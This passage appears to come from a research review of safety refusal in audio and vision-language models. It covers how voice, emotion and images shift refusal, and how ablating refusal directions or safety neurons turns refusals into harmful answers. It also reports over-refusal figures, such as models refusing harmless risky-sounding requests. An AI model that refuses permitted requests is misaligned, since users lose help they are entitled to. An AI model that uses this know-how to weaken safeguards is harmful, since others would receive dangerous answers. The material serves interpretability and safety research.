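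Tone of voice also changes how often models refuse harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of over-refusal in audio models, varied the delivery while holding the speech content and background fixed. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of harmless but risky-sounding queries in a neutral voice, 44.5% in a happy voice and 45.5% in a fearful one. Gemini-2.5's refusal rate rose instead, from 65.8% in a neutral voice to 68.5% in a happy voice and 67.3% in a fearful one. Faster speech raised refusals in Gemini-2.5 and lowered them in MiMo-V2-Omni. If emotion were a general signal of danger, its effects should agree more often across models.

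Emotional speech often differs in speed as well. In Feng and colleagues' recordings, the disgusted versions lasted 8.35 seconds on average and the neutral ones 7.41. Disgust produced the most harmful answers in SALMONN 13B and Gemini-2.0-flash, and slower speech could be part of the reason. Emotion in text can also affect refusal. *EmoRSS* (2026) describes text models that answered a harmless question normally but offered only reassurance once the user added an expression of distress.

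Peng and colleagues found that non-US accents tended to raise the share of harmful answers, and suggest that the training data contained too little speech with such accents. This could mean that models recognise accented words less well, or that safety training rarely covered accented requests. Poor recognition probably plays some part. Wang and colleagues ran their synthesized clips through a speech recogniser and discarded those with more than 5% of words wrong. This removed 9.2% of African English clips and 6.8% of Indian English clips, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the Chinese varieties.

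The speaker's apparent age made little difference to safety in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the only model Han and colleagues tested for this effect. They gave it 290 harmful queries in five synthetic voices, two of them children's. The model responded unsafely to between 68.3% and 72.1% of the queries, depending on the voice, and no difference between any two voices remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

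### Does refusal fall because the model perceives less?

A model may fail to refuse a harmful request because it cannot make out what was said. If poor perception alone explained the effect of changing the voice, refusals would fall but harmful answers would not rise, because a model must understand a request to fulfil it. Feng and colleagues measured both, counting replies without stock refusal phrases as non-refusals and using GPT-4o to judge whether replies followed the request and contained harmful information.

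| Model | Non-refusals, text | Non-refusals, speech | Harmful answers, text | Harmful answers, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN 7B | 19.8% | 87.0% | 23.7% | 28.1% |
| SALMONN 13B | 30.4% | 75.2% | 48.5% | 73.6% |
| Typhoon-audio | 56.4% | 79.6% | 45.2% | 68.2% |
| SpeechGPT | 8.9% | 29.6% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

SALMONN 7B fits the poor-perception explanation well. Its non-refusals rose by 67 points and its harmful answers by only 4.5, so most of the new non-refusals contained nothing harmful. An angry voice had a similar effect, raising the model's non-refusals from 82.7% with a neutral voice to 91.3% and lowering its harmful answers from 34.2% to 22.3%. SpeechGPT also refused less and gave fewer harmful answers with speech.

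In SALMONN 13B and Typhoon-audio, by contrast, harmful answers rose by 25 and 23 points. These models must have understood many of the spoken requests, so poor perception cannot explain the increase. The same is true of MiniCPM-o-2.6 with the very angry voice. That result is the best evidence here of a channel that affects safety more than the task, since anger made the model more likely to answer harmful requests and left it able to do so. The evidence is still indirect, because Feng and colleagues checked that people could hear the right words in the recordings but did not measure whether the models recognized them.

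Phrase matching can count a harmful reply as a refusal. With text input, SALMONN 7B gave more harmful answers than phrase matching counted as non-refusals, presumably because some replies contained an apology and then helped anyway. Results based only on missing refusal phrases should therefore count for less than results based on the content of the reply.

In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out mishearing by scoring safety only on requests that the model had understood. They tested Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal on 14 kinds of unsafe request, all in one neutral voice. They report that safety was about 31% worse with speech than with text in Qwen2-Audio and 22% worse in Phi-4. If these figures cover only understood requests, as the design implies, mishearing cannot explain them. However,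 a language model judged understanding from the replies, and a short refusal gives little sign of whether the tested model heard the details.

Han and colleagues measured understanding and refusal on the same spoken queries. Across nine models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for queries a model had understood and 24.4% for the rest. Models therefore refused less often when they failed to recognise harm, but they also did not refuse about half of the queries they understood. The difference varied between models and was small for Baichuan 1.5, which refused about 36% of the queries it understood and 33% of those it did not (calculated from the published shares), so its refusals can hardly have depended on the kind of understanding the test measured.

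Wang and colleagues tested perception most directly. They wrote requests that were harmless as text but called for a different response because of the voice, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. GPT-4o-Audio gave direct instructions every time it heard a child. Gemini-3-Pro warned or refused in 39.5% of these cases, compared with 92.5% for the best text model when it was told in words that the speaker was a child. The leading models could usually identify the voice when asked about it directly, so the information was available for answering a question but had little influence on refusal.

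This is the reverse of the angry-voice result. Anger affected refusal in MiniCPM-o-2.6 without making it unable to answer, while a child's voice helped other models with a recognition task and mostly left refusal unchanged. Together the results resemble the two-way pattern that would best support separate channels, but they come from different models and tasks. A convincing case would need both results in the same model.

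Poor perception can also make a model look safer. Peng and colleagues compared models that turn sound into continuous vectors with models that turn it into discrete tokens from a fixed set, like the pieces of words in text. They suggest that discrete tokens may better preserve the safety behaviour learned from text. Only three of their models used discrete tokens, however, and they note that two of those, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM, gave fewer harmful answers with speech partly because they handled speech poorly. Much of the apparent advantage of discrete tokens may therefore come from weak comprehension.

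### Inferring features from a swapped channel

A swap changes everything in a channel at once. Replacing an ordinary photograph with a harmful scene changes the objects, the colours and the picture's relevance to the question, so a difference in refusal cannot be assigned to any one of these. A crossed design can at least show whether two channels act independently. Let $R$ be the refusal rate, with $h$ or $s$ for a harmful or safe question and $H$ or $O$ for a harmful scene or an ordinary photograph. The interaction is

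$$I = \big[R(h,H)-R(h,O)\big]-\big[R(s,H)-R(s,O)\big]$$

If the picture raised refusal rates equally for harmful and harmless questions, $I$ would be zero. For Qwen3-VL-32B, Li and colleagues' rates give $(96.8-99.2)-(24.8-8.8)$, or −18.4 points. A negative value could arise simply because a model that already refuses almost every harmful question cannot refuse many more. But that limit cannot explain why the harmful scene lowered refusals of harmful questions in nine of the ten models. Eight of those nine also refused harmless questions more often with the scene. Several of these differences are very small.

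Relevance may explain the reversal. A harmful scene illustrates the harmful question, which makes the request more concrete and perhaps easier to answer, while an ordinary photograph is unrelated to it. Testing harmful scenes that are unrelated to the question would separate the effect of harm from that of relevance. Either way, the model combines the picture with the text before it refuses or answers, and a fixed score for the image alone could not predict the outcome.

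Similar refusal rates are just as hard to interpret. A model might refuse a typed request and a spoken one equally often because both activate the same internal features, or because training produced separate features for each that work equally well. Researchers can distinguish these cases by changing the activations directly, but not by swapping inputs.

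## Removing and adding refusal directions inside the model

In September 2026, Foo and Lee removed a direction from the activations of five audio models, one site at a time, and measured how much the models' tendency to refuse fell.

### The refusal margin and the matched pairs

Audio models usually open a refusal with words such as "I'm sorry" and a helpful reply with words such as "Sure" or "Here", so Foo and Lee looked only at the first token of the reply. Let $P_{\text{refuse}}$ be the total probability that the model gives to a fixed list of tokens that open refusals, and $P_{\text{help}}$ the total for a list of tokens that open helpful replies. The refusal margin is

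$$G = \ln\frac{P_{\text{refuse}}}{P_{\text{help}}}$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards refusing. Each one-unit fall divides the odds of a refusal opener by about 2.7, so a seven-unit fall divides them by more than a thousand.

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful prompts in 14 categories from three text collections. They paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject, such as a request for malware with a question about how incident responders contain it. They converted all 1,176 prompts to speech with a synthesiser. At each site, they fitted a difference-of-means direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done for text. They fitted it on some categories and tested it on four others: drugs, computer crime, biological and chemical harm, and fraud. A direction that captured only the vocabulary of the training categories should do badly on the 238 held-out pairs.

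The table shows how ablation changed the average margin for held-out harmful requests in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers.

| What the researchers removed | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| One direction at the projector | −0.013 |
| Sixteen directions at the projector | −0.14 |
| One direction at layer 8 | −0.10 |
| One direction at layer 14 | −2.51 |
| One direction at layer 16 | −7.10 |
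| One direction at layer 17 | −9.19 |
| One direction at layer 20 | −5.43 |

At layer 16, removing the refusal direction lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. Removing random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02. Restoring a single number for each prompt, its original position along the refusal direction, recovered 95% of the drop. Adding the direction to harmless requests raised their margin by 7.24.

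Blanking the audio encoder's whole output lowered the margin by 4.7 on 16 clips, a smaller effect than deleting one direction in the backbone. A likely reason is that the list of refusal openers includes "I'm" and "Sorry". A model that receives no usable sound may begin "I'm sorry, I didn't catch that", which counts towards refusal in the margin.

### Text and speech share most of the direction

To test whether refusal works the same way for text and speech, Foo and Lee fitted a second direction using the same prompts, entered as text directly into the backbone. Ablating this text direction while the model processed speech had 0.99 of the effect of ablating the speech direction. Transfer from speech to text was weaker, at 0.73. The two directions were very close for a space of several thousand dimensions but not identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.76 (an angle of about 40 degrees). When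 they reworded 47 of the spoken requests, the effect was still 0.75 of the original, so shared wording alone cannot explain the transfer.

This is good evidence that typed and spoken requests trigger refusal through largely the same features in Qwen2.5-Omni. The model may convert speech into something like an internal transcript and then treat it as text. Every clip was a word-for-word reading of a written prompt, so the experiment would not reveal a separate pathway that responds to tone or background sound. Transfer from text to audio may be harder in other models, since *SARSteer*, a steering defence for audio models, reports that methods from text models fail on audio input.

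The size of the effect at layer 16 depends heavily on the harmless prompts used to fit the direction. Most of the harmful prompts were natural commands, while the harmless ones came from a set of templates, so the direction may partly distinguish commands from templates. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with naturally worded harmless prompts from XSTest, ablation lowered the margin by only 1.79. The effect at layer 8 remained far smaller, at 0.03.

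Another control makes even the 1.79 harder to interpret. It used directions fitted between two groups of harmless prompts, so they should be unrelated to harm. Ablating these directions moved the margin by 0.47 on average, but by 1.89 in the most extreme of eight cases. The middle of the backbone clearly matters for refusal, but it is uncertain how much of the 7.10 comes from harmful content.

The other four models also showed their largest effects in the backbone. In each of the three where the researchers report a figure for the interface between audio and language model, ablation there changed the margin by 0.4 or less. But a lower margin did not always change what a model wrote:

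| Model | Average margin before | Change from ablation | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Subtracting the change from the starting margin explains much of this. Ultravox ends at about 5.4 and DeSTA2.5 at about 2.2, so both still lean towards refusal, while the other three end slightly below zero. The subtraction is rough, because the two columns come from separate runs, and Foo and Lee fitted the Audio Flamingo 3 direction on the same prompts they tested. A reply can also open helpfully and then decline. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the sign of the margin matched a judge's reading of the full reply in 81% of cases, and in 97% of those where the margin was more than three units from zero.

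All the speech was synthetic. The contrast between layer 16 and the projector in Qwen2.5-Omni also appeared with three other synthetic voices, but no one has tested it with human recordings. Foo and Lee also did not measure transcription or question answering during ablation, so their results show where refusal depends on a direction, but not whether the model's other tasks depend on it too.

### Reading a feature and using it

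In Qwen2.5-Omni, the direction at layer 8 separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, although ablating it did very little.

For example, suppose a layer stores the fact that a request concerns malware in two numbers, and later layers use only the second. A classifier trained on the first number would be right every time, but deleting that number would not change the model's behaviour. A classifier can also succeed by using a difference that doesn't affect the model's reply. Here it could do well just by recognising the templates.

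Ablating a single layer can also understate its importance, because later layers sometimes rebuild what was removed, which researchers call self-repair. When Foo and Lee removed the directions at layers 8 to 15 together, the margin fell by 6.01, about 85% of the effect at layer 16. But layer 15 has a large effect of its own, so we can't tell from this test how much the earlier layers contributed.

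The mismatch also occurs with features other than refusal. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) studied Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5, which differ in backbone, tokenizer and encoders, and found that the layer where a feature is easiest to read is not the layer where steering it works best. If researchers steer at the most readable layer and find no effect, they may have chosen the wrong layer.

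### Why images look like requests to refuse

D'Incà and colleagues examined whether a refusal direction taken only from text also works for images. They asked three vision-language models to caption safe and unsafe pictures while steering the activations by

$$\bar{h} = h + \alpha\,\langle h, \hat{d}\rangle\,\hat{d}$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $\hat{d}$ is the text refusal direction scaled to length one, $\langle h, \hat{d}\rangle$ is the projection of $h$ onto that direction, and $\alpha$ is the strength. The rule pushes an activation towards refusal if its projection is positive and away from refusal if negative.

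In most layers, the steered models refused more of the unsafe pictures than of the safe ones, so the text direction carries information about harm in images. But they also refused many safe pictures. Steering Gemma 3 at layer 10 made it refuse 96.4% of the safe pictures.

This happened because both safe and unsafe images had large positive projections onto the refusal direction. All images share a strong component unrelated to harm, and part of it lies along that direction. The presence of an image, even a safe one, therefore caused the steering rule to push the model toward refusal.

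To remove this component, the researchers averaged each model's activations on plain images in random colours and subtracted the average from the activation for each real picture, a step they call centring. In a made-up example, an activation has two coordinates, one along the refusal direction and one for something else that all images share. A safe picture lies at (4, 20), an unsafe one at (6, 20), and the average plain image at (5, 20). Before centring, both pictures have positive projections onto the refusal direction, so steering pushes both towards refusal. After centring, they lie at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so steering pushes the safe picture away from refusal and the unsafe one towards it.

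D'Incà and colleagues measured separation as the difference between the two groups' average cosine similarity to the refusal direction. This score was close to zero before centring and rose across layers and models afterwards. In the example, it rises from 0.09 to 2, although the two pictures are 2 apart along the refusal direction both before and after centring. Centring therefore removes a shared offset that had hidden a difference already present in the activations, without adding any information about harm.

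Such an offset could also explain why a blank image changes how readily a model refuses. A constant shift along the refusal direction would move the threshold for refusing but leave the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones mostly intact, which is roughly what Zhang and colleagues found with a white canvas. In the models that became less strict, the shift would have to be in the opposite direction.

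*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* reports that images move activations towards the "safe" side. Its finding could hold in the same model as that of D'Incà and colleagues, although the two seem to contradict each other. The paper compares a request with an image to the text-only version, while D'Incà and colleagues measured the image activations on their own. For example, if a harmful request has a projection of 9 as text and 6 with an image, the image has moved it towards safety, but the projection is still positive.

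### When harmful and harmless inputs move closer together

Images and sound can also shrink the gap between harmful and harmless inputs, which a constant offset leaves unchanged. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026), by Guo and colleagues, measured how far non-text inputs drift from the activations typical of text. Stronger drift was associated with weaker separation along the refusal direction and with more successful attacks. When the researchers counteracted the drift, separation and refusal both recovered, so drift is a cause of the failure to refuse.

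They also found that, after the correction, the model regained its ability to recognise harmful inputs as processing continued. This suggests how drift and collapse are connected. Because each layer transforms its input nonlinearly, an offset at one layer can shrink the gap at the next. Centring the later layer would then come too late, because subtracting a constant cannot restore a lost difference.

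*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang et al., 2026) found a related weakening in models that accept text, images and sound. The refusal vector shrank sharply in the middle layers when the modalities conflicted. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the margin starts to depend strongly on the refusal direction at about that depth, so shrinkage there could well weaken refusal.

The layer at which a refusal signal appears may matter as well as its strength. In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) converted each layer's activation into word scores, as the final layer does to choose the next token, then measured how closely the scores matched a list of refusal words such as "sorry" and "cannot". The match peaked in later layers for attack requests with a generated image than for text-only attacks, and attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later. The researchers suggest that the model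 must first translate the picture into something like text, which leaves fewer layers for refusal to develop.

In their comparison, an image alone was not enough to delay the refusal signal. Direct harmful requests produced a strong signal across all layers, even with a matching image. The signal was late and weak only when the request was indirect, and the image then delayed it further. The method also only reads the activations. Words such as "sorry" may become detectable at a late layer because the model is about to write them, even if the features that cause the refusal formed much earlier.

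### "I will not" and "I cannot tell"

A model may decline a harmless question because the picture does not contain the answer. If one direction controls both this abstention and the refusal of harmful requests, a change made for safety could also affect whether the model abstains or makes up an answer when evidence is missing.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, studied questions that no one could answer from the image provided. For each of three vision-language models, they computed the difference between its mean activations on questions it declined and on those it answered anyway. They then added this direction to the model's activations on 900 new questions, under seven versions of the prompt. Refusal rates rose in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. Neither a random direction of the same length nor one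 computed from shuffled labels raised refusals measurably.

A judge model sorted the refusals by the reason given. Most of the new refusals cited missing evidence or gave no clear reason. Refusals on safety grounds replaced answers to at most 1.1% of the questions, and only under a prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests. This low rate doesn't show that the direction is unrelated to safety, because every question was harmless and a model had little reason to mention safety whichever direction the researchers added. The few safety refusals are consistent with another explanation, that the direction makes the model more likely to decline and the prompt influences the reason it gives.

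Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, worked with questions that an image does answer. They told three models to abstain whenever an answer was uncertain or not visible. The paper calls this a safety constraint, although it concerns uncertainty and not harm. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had answered every question before, now abstained on 28% to 56%, depending on the test. The researchers then subtracted the direction that distinguished abstentions from answers:

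| Test | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 63% → 81% | 32% → 9% | 5% → 10% |
| GQA | 53% → 63% | 28% → 5% | 19% → 32% |
| POPE | 41% → 68% | 56% → 1% | 3% → 33% |

Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the model still had the visual evidence and that the refusal direction kept the model from expressing it. The VQAv2 result supports this, since correct answers rose by 18 points and wrong ones by 5. On POPE, however, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, so guessing would have done about as well. Before the intervention, 93% of the answers the model gave on POPE were correct. The model seems to have abstained there mostly when it would have been guessing, and suppressing those abstentions made it less reliable.

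Phi-3-Vision shows the opposite pattern on POPE. Its correct answers rose from 55% to 85% and its wrong answers fell from 9% to 5%, so it must have been abstaining on many questions it could answer correctly. Whether abstention is separate from competence therefore depends on both the model and the test.

The researchers' other evidence for preserved vision is weaker. They corrupted the image and measured how much the score of the reply's first token changed. When the model abstains, that token might be the start of "Not visible". A change in its score shows that the image affected whether the model abstained, but does not show that the model had the right answer.

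Neither study computed a direction for refusing harmful requests, so neither shows whether the model uses the same direction when it declines for lack of evidence. A direct test would add the harm-refusal direction while the model processes unanswerable questions, and the missing-evidence direction while it processes harmful requests. The closest result is from text models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found separate refusal directions that differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. If multimodal models work similarly, a shared mechanism would make the model decline both harmful requests and unanswerable questions, and the two kinds of refusal would differ in how the model justifies them.

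### Recognising harm and declining to help

Most of these experiments derive their directions by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. A well-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so the resulting direction could represent harm, refusal or both. D'Incà and colleagues deliberately kept only harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, which gives a cleaner refusal direction but makes harm and refusal impossible to tell apart. Separating them requires harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

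Zhao and colleagues found that text models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. They extracted harmfulness from the end of the instruction and refusal from the tokens after it. Foo and Lee fitted their backbone directions at the last position of the prompt, so those directions probably reflect refusal more than harmfulness. Tests with two other synthetic voices support this, since ablation lowered the margin by almost 3 on harmless XSTest prompts that sound dangerous and by about 7 on harmful ones. Foo and Lee therefore call the direction "refusal-linked".

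*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) reports similar evidence from a vision-language model trained to refuse requests that are harmful only because of how the text and image combine. It found directions in the model that detected this kind of harm almost perfectly but did not cleanly control refusal.

More than one direction may also control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions in text models that can each control refusal independently. So even if removing one direction has little effect, others at the same site may still play a role.

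Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular, because later layers combine them nonlinearly. A cosine similarity of zero between a refusal direction and a task direction therefore does not prove that they are separate, even if the neurons are different. Testing for separation requires changing one direction and measuring the other.

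### What changing refusal costs in competence

An early result suggested that changing refusal features also harms performance on harmless tasks, which should not happen if refusal has its own features. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of many features, with only a few active at a time. They strengthened features linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small text model. The model resisted more attacks, but its scores fell on several benchmarks, including questions unrelated to refusal.

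A drop in benchmark scores after adding a refusal direction could mean that refusal and general ability share features, or that any large change to the activations disturbs the model. Researchers can test this by adding a random vector of the same length at the same layer and running the same benchmarks. If the random vector lowers the scores as much, the drop isn't evidence of shared features.

D'Incà and colleagues found that stronger steering along the uncentred direction lowered accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images. They attribute the loss to over-refusal and, at higher strengths, to a general decline in ability. Accuracy, like word error rate, counts both refusals and wrong answers as errors. Scoring only the questions that a model attempts both before and after steering would separate the two effects.

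Milder interventions have reduced task performance much less. In the experiments of Suresh and colleagues, adding the missing-evidence direction changed accuracy by less than half a point in all three models on 650 questions from MMMU, the benchmark from which MMMU-Pro derives. The confidence intervals rule out losses of more than about 1.4 points. None of the steered models refused any of 704 harmless requests to describe a picture. Supervised fine-tuning changed behaviour far more, also without lowering accuracy. InternVL3-2B declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions after fine-tuning, up from 13.9%, and still got 293 of the 650 MMMU questions right, the same number as before. However, up to 31% of its replies now mixed refusal with an attempted answer, which a multiple-choice score would not reveal.

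These figures concern abstention. The downside of steering towards safety refusal is clearer with harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a comparison of steering methods for text models, *LLM-VA* (2026) reports that plain refusal steering in Llama 3.1 8B cut harmful answers on OR-Bench from 3.1% to 0.2%, but raised refusals of the benchmark's harmless requests from 48.2% to 85.6%.

Under the signal detection formulas given earlier, steering lowered the threshold $c$ from −0.91 to −2.02 but barely changed discrimination $d'$, which was 1.92 before and 1.91 after. These figures count every harmful request that did not get a harmful answer as refused. Steering made the model more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, without changing how well it told them apart. The estimate of $d'$ is imprecise because the model refused almost every harmful request, so a few prompts could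 shift it.

More selective methods in the same comparison caused less over-refusal, but one of them hardly changed anything. A variant of AlphaSteer left refusals of harmless OR-Bench requests at 48.7% and the share of harmful answers at 3.1%. Limited side effects are evidence that safety and task features are separate only if the intervention changed refusal.

Removing refusal has generally harmed other abilities less than adding it. Ablating the refusal direction barely changed moral judgement in OLMo-3, and weakening the late refusal signal in Qwen3.5-4B had little effect on instruction following. This may be partly because ablation removes only the part of an activation that lies along the direction, which may be very little on an ordinary question, while steering by a fixed amount shifts every activation equally far. The two kinds of experiment can therefore show different side effects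 for the same direction.

Some directions in multimodal models affect both safety and task performance. In *Two Birds, One Projection*, Han, Seol and colleagues (2026) identified a direction that images introduce because the vision encoder and the backbone fit together imperfectly. They found that it harmed both safety and visual reasoning, so correcting it could improve both.

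## Switching off neurons and weights

A direction in the activations is spread over many neurons, so finding the direction does not show which neurons a model needs in order to refuse. Researchers test this by switching neurons off. Their experiments bear on two easily confused questions: whether the model uses the same safety neurons for text, images and sound, and whether it also uses those neurons for ordinary tasks.

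A neuron can be shared between text and images without being shared between safety and ordinary tasks, or the reverse. One neuron might become active whenever a model is about to decline a request, whether the request came as text or as a picture, but contribute nothing to describing a photograph. Another might respond only to knives in pictures and help the model both to refuse a threat and to name the tools on a kitchen table.

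The attempt to separate safety from utility in the weights goes back to Wei and colleagues, whose overlap scores for a Llama 2 chat model appeared earlier. The weights that scored highest for safety also mattered for utility, so they selected only those that ranked high for safety but not for utility. Removing these weights, about 3% of the parameters, disabled much of the model's safety and left utility mostly intact. Some later studies select weights the same way, which limits what they can show about competence because the method excludes weights that rank high for both.

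### Probe, patch and repeat

Li and colleagues, who crossed questions with images in ten vision-language models, also searched those models for safety neurons. They define a neuron as any single output channel of an attention layer, or of one part of a feed-forward layer, in the backbone. Each model has about a million candidates, far too many to test one by one.

They first put harmful requests that the model refused in one group and harmless requests that it answered in another. They then used a simple classifier, or probe, to find the channels whose activity differed most between the groups. This left about 2,000 channels per model, and they ran a causal test on the 500 highest-ranked.

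In that test, the model read a harmful request while the researchers replaced one neuron's activity with its average over harmless requests, a technique called patching. They measured how far this lowered the probability that the reply would open with a refusal. Disturbing almost any neuron might shift that probability a little, so they did the same to 300 control neurons and computed

$$Z_n = \frac{\overline{\Delta P}_n - \mu_{\text{ctrl}}}{\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

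Here $\overline{\Delta P}_n$ is the average drop for neuron $n$ over 250 harmful requests, and $\mu_{\text{ctrl}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{ctrl}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the drop among the controls. A neuron passed if its drop clearly exceeded those of the controls, after a correction for testing hundreds of neurons.

A single search can miss neurons that take over only when others are switched off, which is the self-repair described in the previous section. The researchers therefore searched in three rounds, switching off every neuron they had confirmed before searching again. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76 neurons in the first round, 22 in the second and 7 in the third.

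### Text refusal depends on about a hundred neurons

The search found 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, or roughly one in 10,000. Switching them all off lowered refusals of directly harmful questions by 43 percentage points on average, from about 92% to 49%. The drop ranged from 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B to 87 in Qwen3-VL-2B, which had the fewest safety neurons and whose refusals fell from 93% to 6%. On 200 questions from a separate collection, refusals fell less, by 2 to 21 points.

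In some models, the neurons seem to control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. On the separate collection, switching off the neurons cut the share of Qwen3.5-9B's replies with a stock refusal phrase by 30.5 percentage points, but cut the share that a judge model counted as refusals by only 7.5. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two shares fell by nearly the same amount (22.5 and 21.0 points), so the neurons affected the decision to refuse in that model.

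Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 50.8% before the change that removed nearly all its refusals and 51.1% after it. At face value, these results suggest that refusal is almost entirely separate from competence.

However, part of the split comes from the method. Li and colleagues switched a neuron off by fixing it at its average for harmless requests. The neuron was probably already near that value on ordinary exam questions, so fixing it there changed little. Setting the neurons to zero would be a harsher test of whether ordinary tasks need them. The researchers compared single neurons with controls, but they don't report switching off a random set of about 88 neurons together.

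MMLU is also an insensitive measure, because a model can become almost useless in conversation and lose little on a multiple-choice exam. In *NeuronTune*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied an existing safety-editing method to 20% of the parameters in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The edited model refused 86% of harmless requests, but its MMLU score fell only from 64.4% to 60.0%.

MMLU contains no pictures, and the visual test that Li and colleagues added, MMMU, provides little evidence. The five models they ran on it scored between 19.6% and 30.8% before any neurons were switched off, which is close to guessing on questions with four options. Switching neurons off changed the scores by about a point at most, but scores that low had little room to fall, so it is still unclear whether competence with images is affected.

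### Few visual neurons, and an uncertain number of directions

To look for visual safety neurons, the researchers ran the same search on 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures, each paired with the neutral question from their swapping experiment. They found only 0 to 9 neurons per model, 40 in total, even though they searched one more part of each layer than they had for text.

Switching off those few neurons lowered refusals by a median of 17 points on held-out pictures from the same collection. On pictures from other sources, refusals changed by at most 6.3 points in any model and sometimes rose. The contrast was greatest in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where one neuron accounted for a 40-point drop on the original collection and no drop on the new pictures. That neuron probably responds to something common in the original collection, since a single dataset supplied 82.5% of its harmful images.

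In two of the models, no neuron passed. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures in the collection, so there was almost no refusal to trace. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90%, so its result is the best evidence here that a model can refuse harmful pictures without depending on any small group of neurons.

But these models use some of the same neurons to refuse harmful text and harmful images. With a harmful scene and the neutral question, the ten models refused 65% of the time on average. Switching off the neurons found with text alone lowered this to about 46%, and refusals fell in nine of the ten models. Switching off the visual neurons changed refusals by −6.9 to +24.0 points. The overlap is probably only partial, since the text neurons accounted for 47% of refusals of harmful questions but only 30% of refusals of harmful scenes.

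Li and colleagues also compared how many directions text refusal and visual refusal occupy. At one layer, they found the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs and ablated increasing numbers of them together, much as Arditi and colleagues had ablated one. They conclude that text refusal saturates at about five directions, while visual refusal needs at least 50. They also ablated random directions, but only in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the change in that model's refusal rate in percentage points.

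| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The text effect levels off at five directions, but it is very small. Switching off the same model's 105 text neurons lowered refusal by 72 points, so these directions contain only a small part of what text refusal depends on. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking is a better example of compact text refusal, since removing five directions lowered its refusal by 48 points and removing fifty lowered it by 52.

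For images, the effect grows from 30 points with one direction to 53 with fifty, but the effect of random directions grows too. After subtracting the random effect, one direction accounts for 25 points, five for 22 and fifty for 28, so a single direction produces nearly all of the effect specific to harm. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the visual effect grew much more, from 7 points with five directions to 42 with fifty, but without a random control it is hard to say how much of that growth is related to safety. The shortage of single visual neurons is well supported, but the figure of 50 directions is not.

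### A core shared by text, images and audio

*SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) seems to show the opposite in models that accept text, images and sound. It reports a small set of neurons that serves safety in all three modalities.

For them, a neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. They scored each unit by its average activation $\bar{a}_i$ over a set of inputs, multiplied by the vector of weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ through which the unit affects the rest of the model:

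$$S_i = \left\|\bar{a}_i\,\mathbf{w}_i\right\|_2$$

The score is high for units that are both active and influential. For each modality $c$, they listed the top 3% of units in every layer on 472 harmful requests ($H_c$) and again on 1,000 harmless ones ($N_c$). They deleted the second list from the first, and the core $U$ is what the three remaining lists have in common:

$$B_c = H_c \setminus N_c, \qquad U = B_{\text{text}} \cap B_{\text{image}} \cap B_{\text{audio}}$$

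They then switched off the core and, separately, an equal number of random units in the same layers. The first two result columns below show attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests, and the last shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test that combines text, images and sound.

| Model | Switched off | Omni-SafetyBench | LinguaSafetyBench | OmniBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Nothing | 29.1% | 29.7% | 48.0% |
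| Qwen2.5-Omni | Random units | 30.4% | 30.7% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Shared core | 45.2% | 52.1% | 48.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | Nothing | 27.7% | 33.7% | 35.7% |
| VITA-1.5 | Random units | 28.3% | 34.5% | 37.0% |
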